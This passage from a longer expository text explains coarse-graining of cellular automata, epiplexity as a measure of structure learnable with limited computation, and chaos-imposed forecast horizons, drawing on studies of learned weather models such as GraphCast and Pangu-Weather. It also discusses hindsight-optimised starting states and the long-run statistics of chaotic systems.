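The results agree for any other starting row too. Both cells of a pair are 1 after two steps only if six cells were 1 at the start: the pair and its neighbouring pairs on either side. The labels therefore also follow rule 128. Running the rule on the labels takes a quarter as many cell updates, since there are half as many cells and half as many steps.

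If we keep the automaton and the pairs but label a pair 1 when at least one of its cells is 1, the rows 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 have the same labels, 111. After two steps the middle pair is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second, so a rule for the labels would have to turn 111 into both 1 and 0, which is impossible. The automaton is as simple as before, but these labels leave out information needed to predict later labels.

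### Coarse-graining the elementary automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary automata. They grouped N neighbouring cells into a block, let one coarse step stand for N ordinary steps, and required the condition to hold exactly for every starting row. They excluded summaries that give every block the same label, because these satisfy the condition without describing anything.

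A failed attempt rules out only one block size and one way of labelling the blocks. There are 65,534 ways to label blocks of four cells with 0 or 1, excluding the two that give every block the same label, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all the two-label summaries for blocks of up to four cells. They also searched for summaries with more labels by giving two block patterns the same label, then merging other patterns as the condition required until it held.

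They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some that behave in complicated ways. Rule 146, for example, makes a cell 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and produces patterns that look random. But labels that mark each block of three cells as 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise follow rule 128. This works because under rule 146 three consecutive 1s can come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

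This coarse-graining leaves out nearly everything that happens under rule 146. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111. After one coarse step the share is about 1 in 512, and after two it is about 1 in 33,000. The forecast soon becomes 0 almost everywhere, which is correct, but the cells keep changing in ways the labels do not show.

Israeli and Goldenfeld call a lost detail relevant if changing it affects the system's later behaviour, and irrelevant if it does not. In rule 146, some six-cell patterns differ only in irrelevant details, and merging them reduces the 64 possible patterns to 62. Changing 010 to 000 in a row under the same rule can produce differences that spread without limit, even though both three-cell patterns have the label 0. Leaving out only irrelevant details preserves the full long-run behaviour and makes the coarse system as complex as the original, so a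 complex automaton can become a simple one only if the summary drops relevant details.

A forecast can be useful even if it leaves out relevant details. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic in which 1 is a car, 0 is an empty stretch of road, and each car moves one place to the right if that place is free. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replace each pair of cells with the number of cars in it (0, 1 or 2). These counts follow an exact rule of their own, and they show where the road is empty and where it is jammed, but not which cell of a pair holds a single car.

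The 16 rules for which no coarse-graining had been found were 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions produced by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search to blocks of seven cells, considering only summaries with two labels. Its program assigns labels to block patterns one at a time and drops an assignment as soon as it violates the condition.

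In one of their examples, the program checks whether pairs of cells under rule 196 can follow rule 192. Suppose it has given 00 the label 0 and 01 the label 1. Starting from 000100, the middle pair is 01 after two steps of rule 196, so its label should be 1. But the starting labels are 010, and rule 192 turns the middle label into 0. The program can therefore reject every summary with these two labels without considering the patterns 10 and 11.

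Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. They found none for 20 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained four of these, perhaps with larger blocks or more labels, but had also failed with the other 16. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so it is an open question whether rule 30 can be coarse-grained.

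Even if rule 30 has no coarse-graining, its centre column has nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s when the starting row contains a single 1. This regularity does not count as a coarse-graining here because a coarse-graining must hold exactly for every starting row, and the regularity fails for a row of all 0s, which never changes.

### What coarse-graining an irreducible system achieves

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that computationally irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarser level, and infer that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity. Their evidence for the first claim is weaker than it sounds, because rule 146 has not been proven irreducible. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule they regard as proven irreducible, on the grounds that it can carry out any computation.

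Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple coarse-graining of rule 110. The automaton never produces the pattern 01010, so if that pattern is labelled 1 and all other blocks of five cells are labelled 0, every label is 0 after the first coarse step. This correctly predicts only that the pattern will not reappear. They describe the result as predictable "however trivial". *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) leaves out this qualification and reports that rule 110 became a much simpler, predictable system. Israeli and Goldenfeld's other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep most of the detail. With blocks of 11 cells, for example, they could eliminate 463 of the 2,048 patterns, all of them irrelevant to the long-run behaviour.

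Albert and Culik built a better example, an automaton with 14 states per cell that can emulate every other cellular automaton. They left part of its rule table undefined. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they could coarse-grain it to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version captures three kinds of persistent structure but misses the more complicated activity around them. An irreducible system can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict, but they may not be the features people want to predict.

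Their longer paper argues that almost all automata can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. The rule for blocks of four cells has a table with 4,096 entries, but the eight entries of the original rule determine all of them. This structure seems to make a consistent summary easier to find. With blocks of two cells and two labels, about a third of the elementary rules can be coarse-grained, compared with roughly one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with four states per cell. The general claim is based on numerical experiments rather than a proof. Some of these experiments counted trivial cases as successes, such as the missing pattern in rule 110, so a high success rate does not mean that most automata have informative summaries.

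### Gliders and limited computation

A forecaster can also save computation by learning what kinds of objects a system produces. The Game of Life, the two-dimensional automaton mentioned earlier, is the standard example. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

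Some patterns under this rule behave like objects. A square of four live cells never changes, and a line of three flips between horizontal and vertical. A glider has five live cells and reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer who knows this can predict that a glider on an otherwise empty board will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without computing the steps in between. The rule determines which cells live or die and has no term for objects or motion. The patterns' object-like behaviour is therefore emergent, meaning that it is a large-scale regularity that follows from the rule but isn't apparent from it.

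A board with many objects requires much more knowledge. The observer has to recognise the objects in the starting state and know how fast each one moves and what each collision leaves behind, which depends on the objects' directions and timing. The rule takes two sentences to state, but a catalogue of objects and collisions could fill a book, and larger boards have room for more kinds of object. Someone with enough computing power to run every step doesn't need the catalogue. The best description of the board therefore depends on how much computing power the observer has.

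### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a measurement. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity and measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from the data. The second is called time-bounded entropy and measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

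The following invented figures show how the two quantities depend on the time limit. Suppose an observer knows the starting states of many Game of Life boards and has to predict their states much later, which take a million bits to record:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left unpredicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| Tracks objects and collisions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
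| Runs every step | 500 | 0 | 500 |

An observer with time to run every step should choose the last program, so the epiplexity is 500 bits and the time-bounded entropy is zero. An observer with too little time for that program should track objects instead. This observer has the most to learn of the three, with an epiplexity of 20,000 bits and an entropy of 100,000. An observer without time for either can only guess, so the epiplexity is 50 bits and the entropy is a million.

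A sequence can have high entropy but low epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random seed into a long sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, its output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. The same sequence is simple by an older measure of information, the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run.

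Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train transformers of different sizes and estimate both quantities from the training. The final loss gives the entropy, and the area between the loss curve and that final level gives a rough estimate of the epiplexity. This area is small if the network learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to describe how one network learns from examples generated by another, and takes two to ten times as long. The rough estimates are usually several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Both methods depend on what transformers can learn by this kind of training, so another kind of learner might find structure that transformers miss.

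### Rules 15, 30 and 54

The researchers first applied these measures to three elementary automata. A network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results were very different:

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

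Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel and the row has moved 48 places, so there is little to learn. Under rule 30 each cell after 48 steps can depend on the whole row, and the networks learned nothing useful for prediction. In a separate experiment a transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, so the difficulty with 48 steps probably comes from the length of the computation. These results fit the suspicion that rule 30 has no shortcut, but they cannot prove it, because networks with at most nine layers may have missed a shortcut that exists.

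Rule 54 produces moving structures that resemble gliders, and the networks gradually became better at predicting it. Finzi and colleagues also used this rule to compare direct with step-by-step prediction over 64 steps. One group of networks predicted only the final row, while another also wrote out every fourth row before it.

With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned to run the rule itself, which takes only a short program. Networks that wrote out a row every 8, 16 or 32 steps had no advantage over direct prediction, probably because each jump was still too hard to make the extra output worthwhile.

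Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks learned to recognise gliders and their collisions. They inferred this from the measurements and did not look for gliders in the networks' activations. Probes and interventions like those used on Othello-GPT would test this more directly.

They also propose a formal definition of emergence, which compares two observers, one with much less computing time. A system is emergent if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the difference in how much they need to predict many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. The researchers have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy gliders and other objects. The experiment on rule 54 is evidence that such systems exist, but it used a single row length, while the definition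 concerns what happens as rows get longer.

### Inferring what the data leave out

If part of the starting state is hidden, a predictor may also have to learn more than the process that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network, with h from 0 to 5. A program can easily generate these data by running the rule and deleting the hidden cells. To predict them well, a network has to infer which of the 2ʰ possible starting rows fits the part of the final row it has already received.

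The networks succeeded, and their loss fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits. Training computation grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the networks were trying every candidate and discarding those that did not fit. At this rate, a few dozen hidden cells would make the task infeasible, even though running the rule forwards would be no harder. Epiplexity also increased with the number of hidden cells.

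In another experiment, the networks could infer the missing information with less computation. They predicted sequences of eight symbols, where a table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. When the researchers hid part of the table, the networks learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence and to read the rest from the table. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was hidden, because the networks then needed both methods.

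The same idea applies to networks trained on records of chess games. Working out the final board from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the final board requires inference. Networks that received the board first had higher loss and higher epiplexity than those that received the moves first. After further training, they were better at judging which side was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, and that this structure may be useless for a particular task.

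The study also estimated epiplexity for text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most, followed by chess games and then photographs, in which over 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable pixel detail. This supports LeCun's complaint that predicting exact pixels wastes a network's capacity. It also gives some reason to doubt that a network learns more from watching than from reading, but only for networks that predict pixels, because the study did not test models that predict latent states.

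### Summaries that networks learn

World models that predict latent states, such as LeWorldModel, learn a coarse-graining. The encoder produces the summary, and the predictor acts as the rule for how it changes. The prediction loss compares the latent state computed from the next image with the one forecast from the present latent state, which are the two sides of the coarse-graining condition. Representation collapse corresponds to the constant summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded. LeWorldModel's latent state came to include a block's position, although nobody specified this in training.

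Israeli and Goldenfeld required the condition to hold exactly for every state, but training only makes it approximately true on the recorded data, so a learned summary can fail in situations the recordings do not cover. A summary can also fail because it leaves out too much information, as illustrated by the Othello networks that partly grouped boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can have the same legal moves now but different ones after the same move, so a summary that records only the legal moves is not enough to predict which moves will be legal later.

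Networks can also learn large-scale regularities when they cannot track the detailed state. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict a chaotic system so far ahead that the starting state no longer helped, and it learned roughly how often the system visits each region. The next section covers this kind of forecast.

### Choosing the variables and the scale

One objection to describing emergent behaviour by coarse-graining is that someone has to choose the summary. Rule 146 has at least two valid summaries, and they describe very different things. Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that the choice is only partly subjective. The system's rule determines which summaries are consistent, and a person decides which of those is useful. A traffic planner can work with the number of cars in each stretch of road, but a driver who wants to know when she will get home needs to track her own car.

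The variable someone cares about may also not be predictable from its own values alone. Tomorrow's temperature in Oslo depends on air that is somewhere else today, so today's temperature in Oslo is not enough to predict it. A forecaster then has to include other variables, even if nobody is interested in them for their own sake. A summary therefore cannot be judged by its size alone, since adding a variable may make the rest predictable.

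A more serious difficulty is that in some systems fine detail does not average out at any scale. In rule 90, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. Labelling each pair of cells with the XOR of the two gives an exact coarse-graining, but the labels again follow rule 90, so the large-scale description is as complicated as the original. One can repeat the procedure to label blocks of 4, 8 or 16 cells. The label of a block of 1,024 cells is the XOR of all of them, so changing any single cell in the starting row changes the label of its block.

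Physical systems can also lack a natural scale. A magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism contains aligned patches of every size, so no block size separates the patches from smaller fluctuations. Physicists can still calculate many of its average properties by working out how the description changes from one scale to the next. This approach is called the renormalisation group, and Israeli and Goldenfeld adapted it to automata.

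A forecaster who knows the whole starting row can still use the shortcut to predict rule 90 easily. If she has measured all but one cell, she may be unable to do better than guessing, whatever scale she chooses for these labels.

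## Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a gap in the forecaster's knowledge far smaller than a missing cell can ruin a forecast, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially even though the system is deterministic. The forecast fails once the initial error has grown large enough to matter, even if the forecaster knows the rule exactly and has unlimited computing power.

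### The Lyapunov exponent

Start the same system twice, from two states that differ by a tiny amount δ₀. If the system is chaotic, the difference after time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate. Formally, it is the value that (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) approaches for an infinitesimal δ₀ as t grows. A positive λ means that errors grow, and they double every (ln 2)/λ. The number L in the bound on compounding errors corresponds to e^λ for one step, except that L is a worst case and λ an average.

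Suppose the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, dividing the initial error by ten adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ, however small the error already was. *HealDA* (2026), a study of the starting states used in learned weather forecasts, gives a doubling time of roughly one day for forecast error in the atmosphere. At that rate, halving the initial error adds one day to the horizon, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about ten days.

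The formula holds only while the error is small. The growth rate also varies with the current state, so some days are easier to forecast from than others. The formula also leaves out the model's own errors, which add to the difference at every step. *HealDA* writes the growth rate of a real forecast as λ + δλ, where δλ is the model's contribution. δλ can be negative if a network damps the variability of the weather it predicts. Errors then grow more slowly, but the forecast isn't necessarily better, since a model that always predicted the average weather would not amplify initial errors either.

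### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least L = 5 cm apart, and the ball bounces between them without friction. Let b be the distance by which the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk. The ball then strikes the disk at an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. The error grows as follows:

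1. A small error db in the path changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R.
2. The ball's new direction is wrong by 2dθ, because the angles of incidence and reflection both change.
3. Over the 5 cm or more to the next disk, this opens a gap of at least 2L·dθ, which is at least (2L/R)db, or 5db.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the diameter of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle may miss it.

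| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring ten times better adds about 1.4 bounces. More computing power adds none, since the path is simple geometry.

Heninger regards 12 bounces as a limit in principle, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict for such a heavy object. If the ball weighs 80 grams and rolls at a metre per second, the principle by itself would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. In practice, the vibration of the atoms in the ball and disks would limit the precision long before that. But the correction makes little difference to the argument, because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

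### Lorenz's finite horizon

In the formula, the horizon can be as long as one likes if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this is not true of some fluids that move on many scales at once. Two nearly identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes this line from his abstract and calls it surprising because it goes beyond ordinary chaos.

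Errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 2,000 km across to systems 4,000 km across, and that each halving of size cuts the time to 63 per cent, as in a common theory of turbulence. An error that starts in features of 500 km then takes 5 + 3.1 + 2.0, or about ten days, to reach the largest systems. One that starts in features of 4 km takes 13.4 days. The times form a geometric series whose sum is 13.5 days, so removing every error down to the size of a molecule would extend the forecast by only about three more hours.

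Nobody has proved that the atmosphere has an intrinsic limit of predictability. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that Lorenz's theory is widely accepted but that there are doubts about his model, mainly because it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an unsuitable distribution of energy across scales. The number of dimensions matters because *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reports that predictability has an intrinsic limit in theoretical models of three-dimensional turbulence but not in those of two-dimensional turbulence. The atmosphere is roughly two-dimensional on large scales and three-dimensional on small ones.

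Detailed simulations support a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages in which tiny differences between two simulations grow. The differences first grow in storm clouds, and after 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two simulations have nothing in common. Waves in the air then spread the differences to the surroundings. Finally, the differences grow to the scale of whole weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unpredictable.

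Lorenz's finite limit has little effect on today's forecasts. Selz and Craig, who call it the butterfly effect, cite an estimate that it takes over only when initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, errors that are already large cause most of the loss of accuracy. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that errors in large-scale weather often limit forecasts of smaller features. Better measurements should therefore still extend forecasts, at the rate the Lyapunov formula gives.

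### Learned weather models

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against what happened. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve the equations of air flow on a grid. Learned models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

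GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours ago. Each state consists of 227 variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, at each of about a million points on the globe. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 of these steps and takes less than a minute. During training, the loss first covered one step and later up to 12 steps, or three days.

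GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Part of this advantage could have come from blurring, because averaging the possible outcomes lowers the expected squared error. Lam and colleagues therefore applied to each forecast the blurring filter that most reduced its error, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 per cent of the combinations.

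Newer models such as GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that each show one possible course of the weather, so their forecasts are less prone to blurring. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures for forecasts of up to two weeks. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use learned models, and *AICON* (2026) presents another global model already in operation.

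Lorenz doubted that anyone could forecast well from past records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of data to forecast by searching the archive for a day when the weather closely resembled today's, a method that suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Neural networks can forecast well with about 40 years of data because they learn a rule that also applies to weather unlike any in the archive.

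Learned models have more trouble predicting extremes that have no precedent. GraphCast predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, but cyclones are common in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of learned models, and cite a 2026 study in which physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking events. But they also cite work on Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 as evidence that a network can learn about an event that is new to one region from similar events elsewhere.

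### The missing butterfly effect

A network can forecast well without having learned how small errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*) started the learned model Pangu-Weather from states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, whereas in a physics-based model they grew quickly.

Their 2026 study repeated the test with Pangu-Weather and five other models, including GraphCast and GenCast, using forecasts that all started on the same day in June 2021. The researchers shrank the usual uncertainty about the starting state by a factor of 1,000 and compared the results with a physics-based model whose grid was fine enough to represent storm clouds. In some of the networks, the differences between forecasts showed no rapid early growth, so a better starting state would extend their horizon without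 limit. In others the differences grew rapidly, but only because of numerical noise, which for some models disappeared on a different type of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that none of the six reproduced this rapid growth in a physically consistent way.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) used the same date to test four models designed to produce ensembles. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. The researchers also conclude that the models have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale errors, but the evidence comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS. For features about 400 km across, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble and never caught up. The other three began with about as much spread as that scale allows, so they could not show rapid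 growth.

The networks are still chaotic. Their errors grow exponentially, but small errors grow at the same rate as large ones, as in a simple system with a single scale. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to coarse-graining of the training data, which leaves out small features and rapid changes. They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, an artificial system in which 256 fast variables influence eight slow ones, using networks with the same design and loss that differed only in their training data.

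Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables accurately because they had learned the average effect of the fast variables without having to track them. However, they showed no butterfly effect, and their Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was only about an eighth of the true one. In networks trained on all the variables at every time step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

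The same researchers trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 reconstructed earlier weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forward prediction. Running the weather backwards should be practically impossible, because processes such as friction erase information about the past, and a physics-based model run in reverse soon breaks down. The result also suggests that such networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

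Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version alone, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with the longest step to 2.0 days with the shortest, and small differences began to grow much faster. They take this as further evidence for coarse-graining. However, the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, so more of the network's own errors also build up. The researchers don't claim that the faster growth of differences is the real butterfly effect, because ERA5 leaves out much of the atmosphere's fine detail even at one-hour steps. The one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which they treat as a warning sign.

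The missing effect does little harm to forecasts of large-scale weather from today's measurements, and may even help them. It matters much more if someone uses a learned model to find out how predictable the atmosphere is.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast for this purpose. They looked for starting states from which the network would reproduce the weather that actually followed, without changing the network itself:

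1. Take the starting state from ERA5 and run GraphCast forward for two days.
2. Measure the squared error against ERA5 at every six-hour step.
3. Trace the error back through the rollout to find out how each number in the starting state contributed to it, and adjust those numbers slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue, up to 14 days.

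They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, none of which were in the training data. Ten days ahead, the mean squared error was on average 86 per cent lower than in forecasts started from the original ERA5 states, with reductions ranging from 77 to 91 per cent. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error, was about 63 per cent lower on average.

Longer forecasts required finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers can express, so for 61 of the dates the researchers switched to 64-bit numbers and optimised over 32 days. They scored these forecasts by correlating predicted departures from the seasonal average with the real ones, using a standard measure of air pressure about 5 km up. The correlation stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, for 27.5 days. By comparison, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in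 the tropics in the simulations with storm clouds that they cite.

The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and independent evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

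Vonich and Hakim then gave the same 732 starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its average error fell most on day four, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day, and some of its forecasts got worse. If the adjustments had simply brought the starting states closer to the truth, a second model should have gained much more from them. Part of the shortfall arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input states and uses a finer grid. An earlier study by the same researchers found similar gains in both models, but it covered only one event, the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

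These results do not show that anyone could have made the forecasts in advance. The procedure chose each starting state using the weather it was then supposed to predict, and the 27.5 days of useful skill lie entirely within the 32 days it had used. The forecasts optimised over 14 days were more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30, as one would expect of forecasts steered close to the real weather for two weeks. After those 14 days, their error is only about as large as an ordinary forecast's after five days, and from then on it grows much as an ordinary forecast's does.

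Chaos also makes this kind of steering easier, because a tiny change to the starting state has a large effect later. The procedure could adjust about 10.8 million numbers. A real forecaster has to choose a starting state using only the observations made so far. Many slightly different states fit them equally well, and she cannot tell which leads to the right weather three weeks later.

Another limitation is the coarse grid. The version of GraphCast in the study has one point per degree, about 110 km apart at the equator, so it can't represent storm clouds, where the errors in Lorenz's argument start to grow. Vonich and Hakim therefore restrict their conclusions to large-scale weather. They also argue that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large scales, because the real atmosphere did contain storm clouds and GraphCast still followed it for a month. That argument would be strong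 if the adjustments had only corrected errors in the starting state, but it fails if they also compensated in advance for the storms' later effects.

### Separating two kinds of error

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* investigated what the adjustments to the starting state had corrected. For 36 dates in 2017, they left the starting state unchanged and instead fitted a separate small correction to GraphCast's parameters for each date. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, about 0.25 per cent of the network's size, reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, roughly as much as adjusting the starting state did. A correction with only 1,536 numbers reduced it by 71 per cent.

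When the procedure could change both the starting state and the network, the average error over ten days fell by 74 to 80 per cent, no matter how the researchers divided the correction between the two. A close match to the real weather is therefore not evidence that the original starting state was wrong.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts; otherwise it could change only GraphCast's parameters. Under this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without the check, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Adding the parameter correction brought GraphCast's improvement back up to 75 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement in the starting state was therefore specific to GraphCast.

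The separation is incomplete. When GraphCast ran from the original starting states, the corrections to its parameters reduced its error by 7 per cent on the first day but increased it by 9 per cent on the fifth, so they don't correct the network's faults in general. The check against Pangu-Weather can also miss errors that the two models share. It measured every change against the weather that followed, so Pangu-Weather's 21 per cent depends on hindsight too.

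Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit to predictability, because they cannot clearly distinguish meaningful corrections from overfitting. A direct test would be to choose the starting states using only observations available at the time and then score the forecasts on later weather. Nobody has yet shown that this gives useful forecasts a month ahead.

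### Statistics after the trajectory is lost

Beyond the forecast horizon, a forecaster can often still predict how frequently a system will be in each kind of state. One simple chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Errors also double at every step, so if the starting number is known only to within a thousandth, after ten steps the number could be anywhere between 0 and 1. But for almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below 0.5 and a tenth of its time between 0.2 and 0.3 in the long run. These frequencies are given by the system's stationary distribution, which another step leaves unchanged. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in Oslo on a particular day next July, but past Julys show which temperatures are likely.

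A learned model can be accurate one step ahead and still get these long-run frequencies wrong, because a long rollout may settle on a constant or drift away from anything in the data. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, prevent the drift by design. Their latent state consists of numbers that each follow a bell curve with variance 1. At every step the model mixes these numbers with the action in a way that preserves the bell curves, then partly replaces each number h with fresh noise ε:

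v = c·h + √(1 − c²)·ε

If h and ε are independent and both have variance 1, the variance of v is c² + (1 − c²) = 1. The latent distribution therefore stays the same over any number of steps, whatever the network has learned. One can find the model's long-run predictions by decoding random latent states, without a rollout.

They first tried this on Lorenz 63, a three-variable system that is the standard example of chaos. For seven trained models, the mismatch with the true long-run distribution after 100,000 steps agreed with the advance estimate. An unconstrained model predicted the next state better, but only 14 to 94 per cent of its rollouts reached 100,000 steps without producing infinite or undefined numbers.

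On twelve simulated control tasks with camera images, every rollout of the constrained model lasted 100,000 steps, compared with about half of those from a similar model with an ordinary transition rule. The ordinary model was more accurate ten steps ahead, with a mean squared error of 0.07 against the constrained model's 0.13. An earlier version of Dreamer was far more accurate than either on the four tasks where Du and Chen tried it, and all its rollouts lasted 1,000 steps, the longest they ran it. The constrained model is guaranteed only to have a long-run distribution that does not drift, and whether that distribution matches the real system depends on what the decoder has learned.

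Networks can also pick up such statistics without being specially designed to. In 2024 Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin tested general-purpose forecasting networks on 135 chaotic systems without training them on those systems. The larger networks often kept reproducing the shape and statistics of a system's motion after their forecasts of its path had failed. A network can do this simply by copying stretches from earlier in the record, which preserves the statistics and requires no information about the underlying rule.

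Long-run statistics from past records are a reliable guide only while the conditions that produced them last. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned climate models can closely reproduce the statistics of the simulations they were trained on. But they cite simplified experiments in which models with missing variables failed to predict how a system responds to an outside influence. A climate model has to make this kind of prediction when greenhouse gases increase. Rare events are a problem even in a stable climate, because 40 years of records will probably not include a flood that occurs once in a thousand years.

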